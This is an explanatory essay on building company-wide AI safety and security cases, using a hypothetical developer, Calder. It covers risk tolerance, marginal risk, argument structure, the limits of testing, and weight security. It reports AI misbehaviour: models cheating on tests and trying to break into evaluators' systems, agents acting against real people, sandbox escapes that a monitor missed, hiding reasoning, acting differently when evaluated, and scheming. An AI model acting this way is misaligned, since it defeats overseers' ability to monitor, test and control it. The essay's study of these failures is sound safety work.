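Calder's case should include the small model it published, even though the company cannot recall it. Otherwise, Calder could reduce the risk counted in its case by publishing weights. Brundage and colleagues focus on models whose weights are not public, because the safeguards and governance for published weights are quite different. An organizational case therefore has to cover more than their proposal does.

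### How much risk is acceptable

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) proposes setting a risk tolerance, a maximum permitted level of risk, preferably stated as probability times severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to measure, the tolerance would instead limit the probability of a specified event, for example to a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

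A risk tolerance is meant to be the total risk that society accepts from AI. Suppose the tolerance for an event is a 10% chance per year. If ten developers each treated that 10% as their own allowance, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such event in a year would be 65%. A company therefore needs to know its share of the total before it can use the tolerance, and no regulator has assigned shares.

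In American aviation, the regulator limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one per 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single plane. Campos and colleagues think regulators should also set the risk tolerance for AI, through democratic processes. Until then, they want each developer to publish its own. A developer that doesn't publish one still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell what that level is.

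Since nobody can measure such small risks directly, Campos and colleagues translate the tolerance into pairs of measurable thresholds, one for danger and one for control. For instance, if a model can complete certain hacking tasks, its safeguards must stop a certain share of attacks. To choose the tasks, a company might ask experts what a model would need to be able to do to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. The quality of the thresholds then depends on the quality of the experts' estimates.

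Most companies have set capability thresholds without first setting a risk tolerance. These thresholds describe what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards apply. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on who wants to misuse the model and what stands in their way. Making the limits numerical does not solve this problem by itself. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compared company frameworks as of November 2025, found that xAI had numerical limits. Its model was to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark. Neither limit was tied to a particular way of causing harm.

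*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining a tolerance that outsiders could verify. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting systems into categories by expected harm and deciding the response to each category in advance. This would at least prevent a company from choosing its response after seeing an inconvenient result.

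British safety law instead requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company may stop when the cost of a further precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement in safety. Feakins and colleagues suggest using ALARP for harms so large that their severity seems infinite. But weighing cost against improvement requires a finite value for the harm, because no precaution is disproportionate when the possible loss has no limit. A company could also do everything practicable and still be very dangerous, so ALARP normally comes with a maximum level of risk that the company must not exceed, whatever the cost.

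A company can also weigh risk against benefit. Anthropic has committed to explaining in its reports whether it believes that benefits justify the risks it identifies. This approach openly acknowledges that people accept risk from AI because they expect benefits. However, Ziosi and colleagues regard cost-benefit analysis as a poor fit for safety-critical decisions under great uncertainty, partly because it is hard to apply to harms that nobody can quantify. A company that does the weighing itself also has a conflict of interest, because it collects much of the benefit while the public bears much of the risk.

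These approaches can be combined if the numerical limit is applied first. Calder's board might set a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, require the company to reduce risk further wherever practicable, and consider benefits only for activities that are under the limit. This figure is arbitrary, and a real one would need a better source than the board of the company that has to meet it.

### Absolute and marginal risk

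Suppose Calder cannot reduce risk below its ceiling, but a competitor offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Calder might argue that its own model adds little to the existing danger. This argument concerns marginal risk, the difference in risk relative to some baseline, rather than absolute risk, the total amount.

Possible baselines include human performance, the company's previous model and the state of the world in an earlier year. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and at least six of these referred to risk relative to competitors' models.

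A good argument for considering only marginal risk is that if a terrorist can get the same help elsewhere, a filter on Calder's model protects nobody, and the money might do more good on another safeguard. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Marginal risk is also easier to estimate, because testers can compare how well people perform a task with and without a model.

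Williams and colleagues show that the argument depends on several conditions, even for deliberate misuse. Calder would have to know how capable the competitor's model is and how good its safeguards are, which competitors often keep confidential. The terrorist would have to know about the weaker model and be able to switch to it easily. The two models together must also be no more useful than one alone, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely because different models have different strengths.

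The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second such model with its own users harms more people. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second model with the same chance roughly doubles the total risk.

More seriously, every developer can make the same argument at once. One commenter on a forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* imagines three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause the harm. The chance that at least one of them does so is 99.2%. Without any one of them, it would still be 96%, so each can truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points. The problem gets worse over time if the baseline shifts with each release. If each new model is allowed to add 10% to the existing risk, twelve models could roughly triple it.

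The post itself asks whether anyone would accept such reasoning from a virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Williams and colleagues note that biosecurity researchers sometimes reason this way about viruses that several laboratories already hold, though under strict regulation. They also describe a worker who develops cancer after a career at five asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could say that its own precautions would not have prevented the cancer, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five operators liable.

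The main argument for absolute risk is that it is the risk people face. It also cannot look acceptable merely because everyone else is equally dangerous. But estimates of absolute risk involve a lot of guesswork, and a company that kept to a strict absolute limit might stop work while less careful rivals carried on.

Even an absolute claim needs a baseline, because Calder should not have to count an attack that would have succeeded with a textbook and a search engine. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. The earlier baseline suits a top claim better because it stays fixed. Calder can use it for the claim and report the comparison with competitors separately,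 so that readers can see how much depends on that comparison.

Calder's top claim is now specific enough for someone to argue against: *what Calder does in 2027 creates less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people and would not have happened with the technology of 2023.*

### Ways to divide the claim

Nobody can directly support a claim that broad with evidence, so the author has to divide it into parts. The author can do this in at least four ways, each of which makes some problems hard to see.

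| Division | Calder's branches | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| By type of harm | Misuse, theft, unintended behavior | Shared causes, such as one administrator's account that opens every server |
| By surface | Flagship, research model, pharma variant, published weights | Effects of one surface on another, such as the research model writing code that trains the next flagship |
| By lifecycle stage | Development, release, use, retirement | The total risk at any moment, since Calder has models at several stages at once |
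| By Brundage and colleagues' lenses | Models and systems, computing hardware, governance | Which harms a weakness could lead to |

Feakins and colleagues divide the top claim by harm first. Their example starts from the goal that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". They split this goal into two hazards, weapons capabilities and a model that deceives its developers, and then split each hazard by lifecycle stage. This works well for a single system because a reader can follow one danger from training to monitoring after release. At a company with several models, the author also has to specify which model each argument covers.

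A division by surface makes it harder to leave out a model, and it suits a company whose teams each run one product. But an attacker could plan with the flagship and take the questions it refuses to the small published model, which has no filters that Calder can enforce. The branch for each model might still look acceptable on its own.

The lenses are useful for organizing an audit, since examining a server room takes different skills from testing a model. But they work poorly as branches of a claim about probability. Governance affects every other source of harm, so its share of the risk can't be separated out and added to the share from hardware.

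Since Calder's limit is about harm, it makes sense to divide by harm first and by surface second. The author can then lay out harms and surfaces as a grid and look for empty squares, such as theft of the pharma variant. The author can also use the lenses to check whether each square has evidence about the model, the machines and the people in charge.

### Calder's case in outline

- **Top claim:** what Calder does in 2027 creates less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people and would not have happened with the technology of 2023. *Context: the boundary above, including the weights already published.*
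  - **Misuse:** the chance that someone causes such an event with access that Calder provided is below 4 in 100,000.
    - The flagship's filters and account checks stop serious attempts.
    - Only approved employees and contractors can use the research model, and Calder would notice misuse in time.
    - The drug company limits the pharma variant to vetted scientists.
    - The published model is too weak to help.
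  - **Theft and tampering:** the chance that someone causes it with a stolen or altered model is below 3 in 100,000.
    - Outsiders cannot reach the weights on Calder's own or rented servers, including those of the model in training.
    - No insider can copy or alter the weights alone.
    - The drug company's data center is as well protected as Calder's.
  - **Unintended behavior:** the chance that a model causes it without anyone intending this is below 3 in 100,000.
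    - The flagship and the pharma variant lack the ability or the access to do so.
    - The research model and the model in training cannot act outside a monitored environment.
  - **Complete inventory:** the case covers every surface on which a Calder model runs.
    - Storage records account for every copy of the weights.
    - Computing records account for every large job.
    - Interviews with staff and customers reveal no unlisted use.
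  - **Lasting safeguards:** the protections above will stay in place throughout 2027.
    - Nobody can switch off a safeguard without a second person's approval.
    - Every new model or setting goes through the same checks before anyone uses it.

*Assumption: misuse, theft and unintended behavior are the only significant routes to such an event.*

The three limits add up to 10 in 100,000, which is the ceiling. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so adding the limits is valid even if the routes share causes. But the sum covers only the listed routes and surfaces. If an engineer has copied the research model to a forgotten test server, the top claim may be false even if all three limits are right for the listed surfaces.

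Computing records are the most promising evidence for the inventory claim because they do not rely on anyone's memory. If Calder paid for 10 million chip-hours in a month and its logs account for 9.4 million, the other 600,000 could be idle time or a training run that nobody listed. This check would miss small jobs, which could include running a copied model, since that can take far less computing than training one.

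The assumption about routes is weaker still. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety about unpredictable, high-impact failures. The safety case's author can ask outsiders to search for missing routes and report how much effort they put in.

### When the claim fails

An author may do all this properly and find that the top claim is false. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. They mostly use favorable examples because companies cooperate with audits and may fix problems before publication. An organizational case should also be able to reach an unfavorable conclusion. Otherwise it would repeat the failure of the Nimrod safety case, where everyone assumed the conclusion from the start.

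Suppose testers hired by Calder walk out of the drug company's data center with a copy of the weights. Calder has good evidence that theft is easy there, and if the stolen model could help someone build a weapon, the risk probably exceeds the limit. If the drug company refuses to let anyone inspect the building, Calder cannot support its claim, but it has not shown that the risk is too high. In either case, an honest report would be a risk profile with the problem at the top. In it, Calder might state that misuse of the flagship is within its limit, theft of the pharma variant is not, and the inventory is uncertain.

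Calder could respond by withdrawing the variant or paying for better security at the site. It could also raise the ceiling, move the drug company outside the boundary or switch to a comparison with competitors, any of which would make the top claim look sound again without making anyone safer. The published case should therefore keep the original claim alongside any later version and the reason for the change.

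## Technical results about models and safeguards

Calder's outline includes the claim that its small published model is too weak to help anyone cause a catastrophe. No test can show this directly. If the model answers 31 of 100 biology questions correctly, for example, someone still has to argue from those answers to a conclusion about weapons.

### Four kinds of argument

Much of the work on AI safety cases builds on a classification by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). They sort arguments that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe into four kinds, and compare them to reasons for thinking a robber won't steal a diamond.

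| Argument | Claim about the AI system | Claim about the robber |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It could not cause the harm even without restrictions | The robber is an infant |
| Control | Safeguards would stop it or its users | The robber is in jail |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended | The robber does not steal |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser says that it is safe | The head of the security company says that the diamond is secure |

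Inability arguments are the easiest to make. Clymer and colleagues thought developers could already make them using tests of dangerous capabilities, which could be strong evidence. But they expected these arguments to stop working long before AI could do half of a large economy's mental work.

At least one model is now too good at hacking for its developer to argue that it lacks the ability to cause serious harm. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra describes it as the company's first model to reach a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore has to rely on safeguards, or on the model's good behavior, to argue that Astra won't cause a serious cyberattack.

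A control argument has the same form as an inability argument, with the safeguards added. Testers look for the best way around the safeguards and fail to find one that works. The argument also requires secure model weights. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) applies the classification to AI systems that might manipulate a company's staff. It predicts that control arguments will eventually fail too, because once a model is about as good at manipulation as human experts, the testers' best attempt no longer shows the most the model could do.

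A developer who argues that a model is trustworthy needs evidence about how it behaves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. Such evidence is weakest for rare failures. If a model passes *n* independent tests, the developer can be 95% confident only that the model's failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 passed tests, the true rate could still be almost 1 in 1,000, or nearly 1,000 failures a day for a product that handles a million requests a day.

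Engineers of aircraft and power plants have the same statistical problem, and they compensate by understanding in detail how the system works. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) considers this infeasible for AI, because developers arrive at a model's behavior by experiment and cannot trace how the model works inside. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components that engineers can verify, which amounts to a control argument.

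No developer can yet rely on deference to an AI adviser, because it would first need to argue that the adviser is trustworthy. Developers do often use a limited version of deference, in which one AI system monitors another, and a case that relies on such a monitor needs an argument that the monitor works.

### From a test result to a conclusion

Calder can only argue that its small published model is unable to cause serious harm, since anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards or retrain the model to behave differently. To support the claim that the model gives novices no serious help with a biological weapon, Calder might cite a trial of other companies' best models, which were more capable when Calder published its own in 2025.

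Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and leading AI models, and the rest only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The internet-only group is close to the baseline in Calder's top claim, which is a world without recent AI.

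The argument from this result to Calder's claim has several steps:

- **Claim:** the published model gives novices no serious help with a biological weapon.
  - **Claim:** the trial measured the ability that matters.
  - **Claim:** the participants drew out the full help that the models could give.
  - **Claim:** the models in the trial were at least as helpful as Calder's model is in the form people use today.
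  - **Claim:** any help that remains is too small to count as serious.
    - **Evidence:** the results of the trial.

How much AI appears to help novices can depend on which ability a test measures. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, tested novices on written and programming tasks, using models of about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks for which the study had expert scores. A company with only this study might conclude that AI helps a great deal, while one with only the laboratory trial might conclude that it hardly helps.

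The laboratory trial is more relevant to Calder's claim, because a person who can answer questions about a procedure may still be unable to carry it out. But its participants worked alone for a limited time on stand-in tasks. A real group could divide the work and keep trying, but it would also face obstacles that the trial left out.

A test can also measure the wrong thing if the model cheats. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, looked for cheating in its capability tests and treats the rates it found as minimums. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a hacking test impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. Cheating may inflate the score for the skill being tested, although it can reveal a different skill.

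People with more practice using AI might get more out of the same models than the study participants did. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices missed some of the available help. Participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using AI and rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Clymer and colleagues recommend training the model on examples of people doing the task, then testing it again. If the model still fails, that is strong evidence that it lacks the ability. But the training might have used too few examples, or demonstrated a method that doesn't suit the model. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training to hide what it can do.

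The companies whose models were in the laboratory trial had switched off their safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. This makes the trial better evidence of the models' abilities, because no filter could hide them. However, people have been able to modify Calder's model since 2025, for instance by training it on biology papers or connecting it to newer tools, so the versions in use may differ from the one tested.

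Clymer and colleagues suggest demonstrating a margin of safety to allow for such changes. Testers give the model easier versions of the dangerous task. If it fails even those, a modest improvement is unlikely to make it dangerous. Calder needs a large margin because it cannot take the model back.

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, so the similar completion rates with and without AI are weak evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues pooled results across the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 means that AI made success less likely.

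These figures matter a great deal once Calder tries to connect them to its limit. Suppose that without AI, the chance of a novice causing a catastrophe in a given year is 1 in 10,000, and that every novice who tries uses Calder's model. If the model multiplies the chance of success by *R*, then:

*added risk = 1 in 10,000 × (R − 1)*

With *R* at 1.42, the added risk is 4.2 in 100,000, just above the 4 in 100,000 that Calder allows for all misuse. With *R* at 2.62, it is about 16 in 100,000, four times the allowance. If *R* is 1 or less, the model adds no risk. The starting figure of 1 in 10,000 is invented, and a multiplier from laboratory tasks may not apply to an attack. Still, the trial alone is compatible with Calder being well within its limit or far above it. Calder would have a better argument if its own model failed the easier tasks by a wide margin.

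### What a company-wide case adds

Clymer and colleagues already extend their safety case beyond individual models to what they call the macrosystem, which is all the AI systems that a developer wants to deploy and the staff and software that support them. They divide it into subsystems, such as a model and the filter that checks its output, and make a safety argument for each. They then look for harm that subsystems could cause together.

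An organizational case also covers models that nobody is proposing to deploy. Its inventory should record the argument Calder uses for every model on every surface, and the tests behind that argument. The partial inventory below covers deliberate misuse. In this example, Calder has thoroughly tested the flagship and wants to know how far those results apply elsewhere.

| Model and surface | Argument | Do the flagship's results apply? |
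|---|---|---|
| Flagship, public website | Control | Yes, while the configuration stays the same |
| Research model, internal machines | Control | No, because it is more capable and has different safeguards |
| Pharma variant, customer's data center | Control | Only the results about ability, because Calder removed some of the filters |
| Successor, rented servers | Control | No, because its abilities are still changing |
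| Small model, published weights | Inability | Only if the flagship fails a task that the small model should find harder |

A company with dozens of model variants cannot test each one fully, so it has to assess some as a group. The simplest reason to group models is that they have the same weights, as the flagship and the pharma variant do. The company can also group models when one of them has both the greatest ability and the weakest safeguards, because if that model is safe enough, the others should be too.

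This reasoning has to be specific to a type of harm. A small model that a customer has trained on chemistry may be better than the flagship at chemistry, even if it is worse at almost everything else. Calder could check its grouping by fully testing a few randomly chosen members. If one was more dangerous than the supposed worst case, the results for the whole group would be in doubt.

The inventory should include the places where the company runs its tests, because testing a dangerous ability means having the model use it, possibly before the model has any of its normal safeguards. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI says that AI agents in one of its hacking tests went beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and tightened its controls on internet access.

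Calder also has to keep checking that the system it runs matches the one it tested. It could store each test result with an exact record of the weights, instructions, tools, filter settings and rules for routing requests. Software could compare that record with the live system every day and flag every claim that relies on an outdated result. Most differences will be harmless, such as a reworded greeting, so someone has to decide which ones require a new test. Calder could also run a small, fixed set of tests on the live product, which might reveal a change missing from its records. It would need the drug company's permission to do either for the pharma variant.

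### Where current tests fall short

A good inventory cannot make up for tests that no longer produce clear results. This can happen through saturation, when models score so close to the maximum that a test can't distinguish between them. If a model passes every test of a dangerous ability, the developer can't claim a margin of safety and may not know how far the model is above the danger level.

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how hard a task Astra can do without doing so, based on how long the task takes a person. The paper reports that Astra nearly saturated its tasks, so it could only estimate that Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take people between 8 minutes and an hour. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

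This ability matters for control arguments because monitors often read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated.

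In *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 reports results from AISI's tests. Without written working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best. Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when testers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

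AISI also told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These percentages exclude refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there.

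The 45% figure is more relevant to a control argument, which assumes that the model is trying to escape. But AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so neither figure is an estimate of how often the released product would escape. The monitor also caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful where misbehavior is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. A company making a control argument should therefore specify which kinds of misbehavior its monitor can catch, and check this again for each new model.

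A different problem for trustworthiness arguments is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently in it. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It did not necessarily change its behavior in all of those runs, and the evidence on how much such suspicions affect behavior is mixed.

A forum post by peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes a quick experiment on a task that tempts models to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment covers one artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

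*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compares how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect from models that behave well only when someone is checking.

Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A false description of the test moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. This may also explain the result for Fable 5.2, because the added line included both the fact that it was a benchmark and the benchmark's subject.

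Calder should therefore compare its test results with samples of real use and investigate a large gap in either direction, because even a test that makes a model look worse than it is could hide a real improvement or decline. Outside researchers are also beginning to check companies' tests. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week project in which Transluce staff would examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation.

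### A criticism from safety engineering

According to Feakins and colleagues, much of this research uses the term "safety case" without enough of the engineering method behind it. They object to the research's focus on deployment, and they point to a published template in which the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. This omission is a serious fault. If Calder's case also left out the argument, it would contain only a laboratory trial and a conclusion about weapons, and a reader would not see the assumptions about practice, modification and acceptable risk.

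Feakins and colleagues also criticize two recommendations by Clymer and colleagues. They think the first, turning parts of safety cases into fixed rules, would undermine the flexibility that is the point of a safety case. The second is to have outside experts write a "risk case" against the system for decision-makers to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave's risk cases, which the defense ministry rejected, were meant to replace safety cases.

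To show what they would do instead, they work through two hazards. The first is a model that could help with weapons. They start with its training data, which contains relevant science that the developer cannot remove completely. The developer then trains the model on human feedback, which reduces dangerous answers but does not eliminate them. Next, it adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The person responsible for the risk decides whether to accept the remaining risk and any side effects, such as a model that flatters its users.

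The second hazard is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. The critics cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive AI, in which deliberative alignment reduced such scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A developer might accept the rest as residual risk.

The examples show what the developer did at each stage and why. But the "under 1%" rate was measured in tests, and a model that recognizes the tests could have a different rate in use. Even if the rate were the same, 1% could be far too high for a model that runs millions of times a day with access to important systems. The critics' method still depends on the same kind of test results, and someone still has to argue from them to a conclusion.

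The criticized researchers could reply that they never intended to cover everything. Clymer and colleagues chose to focus on deployment, including internal use, and noted that their method could be adapted to training decisions. They also wanted auditors to keep checking a safety case after release and to withdraw approval if it no longer held. Buhl and colleagues mention that some safety cases begin before development and change throughout a system's life. In a 2024 statement, AISI called its early work "sketches" and expected full cases to include evidence about the company's organization.

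Clymer and colleagues have a good answer to the objection about risk cases. They proposed a second document written by challengers, so the ministry's rejection of a replacement for safety cases is only weak evidence against their proposal. The Nimrod safety case failed partly because nobody challenged it properly. They can also partly answer the objection about fixed rules, because they proposed such rules only where appropriate and wanted developers to state the argument behind each one.

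Evidence from development would be weaker for AI than for aircraft engines, because engine designers can explain why a particular alloy or blade shape makes a failure less likely, while AI developers often can't say how a training decision will affect a model's behavior until they test it. That difference is not a reason to leave the evidence out.

The critics are right that risks can arise before release, and for a whole company this is their most important point. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Calder's researchers may give the successor model access to code and tools months before anyone proposes to release it. If Calder waits until the release decision to write a safety argument, it will have none during those months.

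## The security side of the case

A model is worth stealing while it is still in training, long before its developer has written an argument for releasing it. Calder therefore needs a security case at every stage of its work, as well as a safety case.

### Why an adversary changes the argument

Evidence has to be judged differently when someone is trying to make the claims false. Suppose a building has 50 doors and one is unlocked. A tester who tries one door at random gets in 2% of the time, but a thief with all night to try them gets in every time. For the same reason, the average strength of Calder's defenses hardly matters, and Calder has to find the weakest one before an attacker does.

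A record with no known breaches is weak evidence that a company is secure. More capable attackers target a model as it becomes more valuable, so past years without a breach are a poor guide to future ones. A theft may also go unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

Publishing the evidence can make a company less secure, because a list of its unrepaired flaws would help an intruder. An aircraft's hazards, by contrast, stay the same however many people read about them. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends building databases of attackers' methods, and advises the databases' owners to consider limiting public access to avoid helping attackers.

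In a 2013 paper, *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud took an existing safety case and examined how an attack could affect each part of it. Some claims then need extra evidence, for example that nobody tampered with a component before it arrived from the supplier. Others may hold for a shorter time than the engineers planned, because attackers keep improving after the equipment is installed.

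### How safety depends on security

The same exercise on Calder's case gives a list of things to protect and the safety claims that depend on them.

| Asset | What an attacker could do | Claim that would lose its support |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run a copy without Calder's filters | Safeguards stop serious misuse |
| Training data | Teach the model a hidden behavior | The model will behave as it did in tests |
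| Code | Change how a safeguard works | The live system matches the one that Calder tested |
| Customer data | Pose as an approved user | Calder knows who is using its models |
| Monitoring systems and test records | Hide misuse, or turn a failed test into a pass | Every claim that relies on those records |

Stolen weights are the hardest loss to repair, because Calder can change a password but cannot recall a copy or filter what it does. Calder's limit for catastrophes from theft and tampering is 3 in 100,000 for the year. For theft alone:

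*risk from theft = chance of theft × chance that the stolen model leads to a catastrophe*

If the chance of theft is 1%, the second factor has to be below 0.3%. If a determined government has a 20% chance of success, the second factor has to be below 0.015%. To support either figure, Calder would need very good evidence about the model's abilities, so weak security makes the tests of those abilities more important.

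The damage from altered test records is less visible but affects more of the case. Calder can repeat a test if it finds one false result, but if it finds that anyone on the testing team could have edited the results database for six months without leaving a trace, it has no good reason to trust any result from those months. Calder can reduce this risk by storing a cryptographic fingerprint of each result somewhere the testers don't control. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the result file, and it no longer matches the file if anyone alters it.

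Security also depends on safety. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the company's own models among the threats to its security, since a model might break out of the systems that contain it. This can make an organizational case circular. Calder might argue that the research model is safe because its monitors are secure, and that the monitors are secure because the research model would not attack them. The GSN standard forbids this kind of circular argument. Calder can avoid it by arguing that the monitors would remain secure even if the model attacked them.

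### Ranking the attackers

"Our weights are secure" is too vague to be a claim, because defenses that stop an amateur may not stop a foreign intelligence service. The usual scale for security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute. Each of its five security levels (SL) describes the strongest class of attacker that a company could probably stop.

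| Level | Class of attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | 10 people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organizations, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
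| SL5 | The most capable of those organizations, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The scale covers theft of weights, so a high level would not establish that Calder's test records are safe from tampering. It also measures attackers in people, time and money as of 2024, and AI agents can now do some of those people's work. An attack that took ten professionals in 2024 may take fewer today, so defenses that once met SL3 may no longer do so. A claim that uses the scale should specify the year and which AI tools it assumes attackers have.

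Outsiders can say little about which RAND security levels companies have reached as of 2026. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, but a company's actual level may differ from the recommended one.

Anthropic reports that it began a company-wide security effort in April 2026 after concluding that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses, partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had met the criteria for returning to their normal work by early summer.

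Anthropic gives neither those criteria nor a RAND level. The measures should make theft harder for anyone, but they could fit several RAND levels. Whether they would stop a government's best team depends on details that the company has good reason not to publish.

### Routes and defenses

Calder decides to argue for SL3, and its security team divides the claim by route of attack:

- **Claim:** no attacker in RAND's first three classes can copy or alter Calder's weights in 2027. *Context: attackers have the AI tools available in that year.*
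  - **Networks:** outsiders cannot reach the weights from the internet.
    - **Evidence:** a penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in.
  - **Suppliers and contractors:** a breach at another company does not give the intruder a way to the weights.
    - **Evidence:** a list of every outside connection, and tests that start from those connections.
  - **Staff:** no employee can copy or alter the weights alone.
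    - **Evidence:** access records, and an exercise in which a trusted employee tries.
  - **Buildings:** a visitor cannot reach the machines.
    - **Evidence:** entry records and unannounced tests.
  - **Calder's models:** a model on an internal machine cannot reach the weights or switch off its monitors.
    - **Evidence:** tests in which the model tries, in a closed copy of the system.
- **Governments:** *no supported claim. Calder does not know whether it could stop a government that made this theft a priority.*

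The last line is necessary because the 3-in-100,000 limit covers theft by anyone. Calder can't show that it meets the limit until it can estimate the risk from governments, even if all five routes are secure against everyone else.

Ee and colleagues would call this a threat-based approach. It concentrates on what attackers do, but it can miss routes that nobody has thought of. They also describe a functional approach, which starts from what an organization has to do, such as guarding against insiders. This offers some protection against unknown threats, but a company may struggle to set priorities or judge whether its measures cover a particular threat. One American government catalog lists about 1,000 security measures in 20 groups. Calder could organize its case by route and then use the catalog to look for omissions.

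The risk from contractors is easy to underestimate. Tom's Hardware reported that a group of outsiders used information from a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI, to help them gain access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted. Using a model is less serious than copying its weights, but a developer that examined only its own network would have missed where the problem began.

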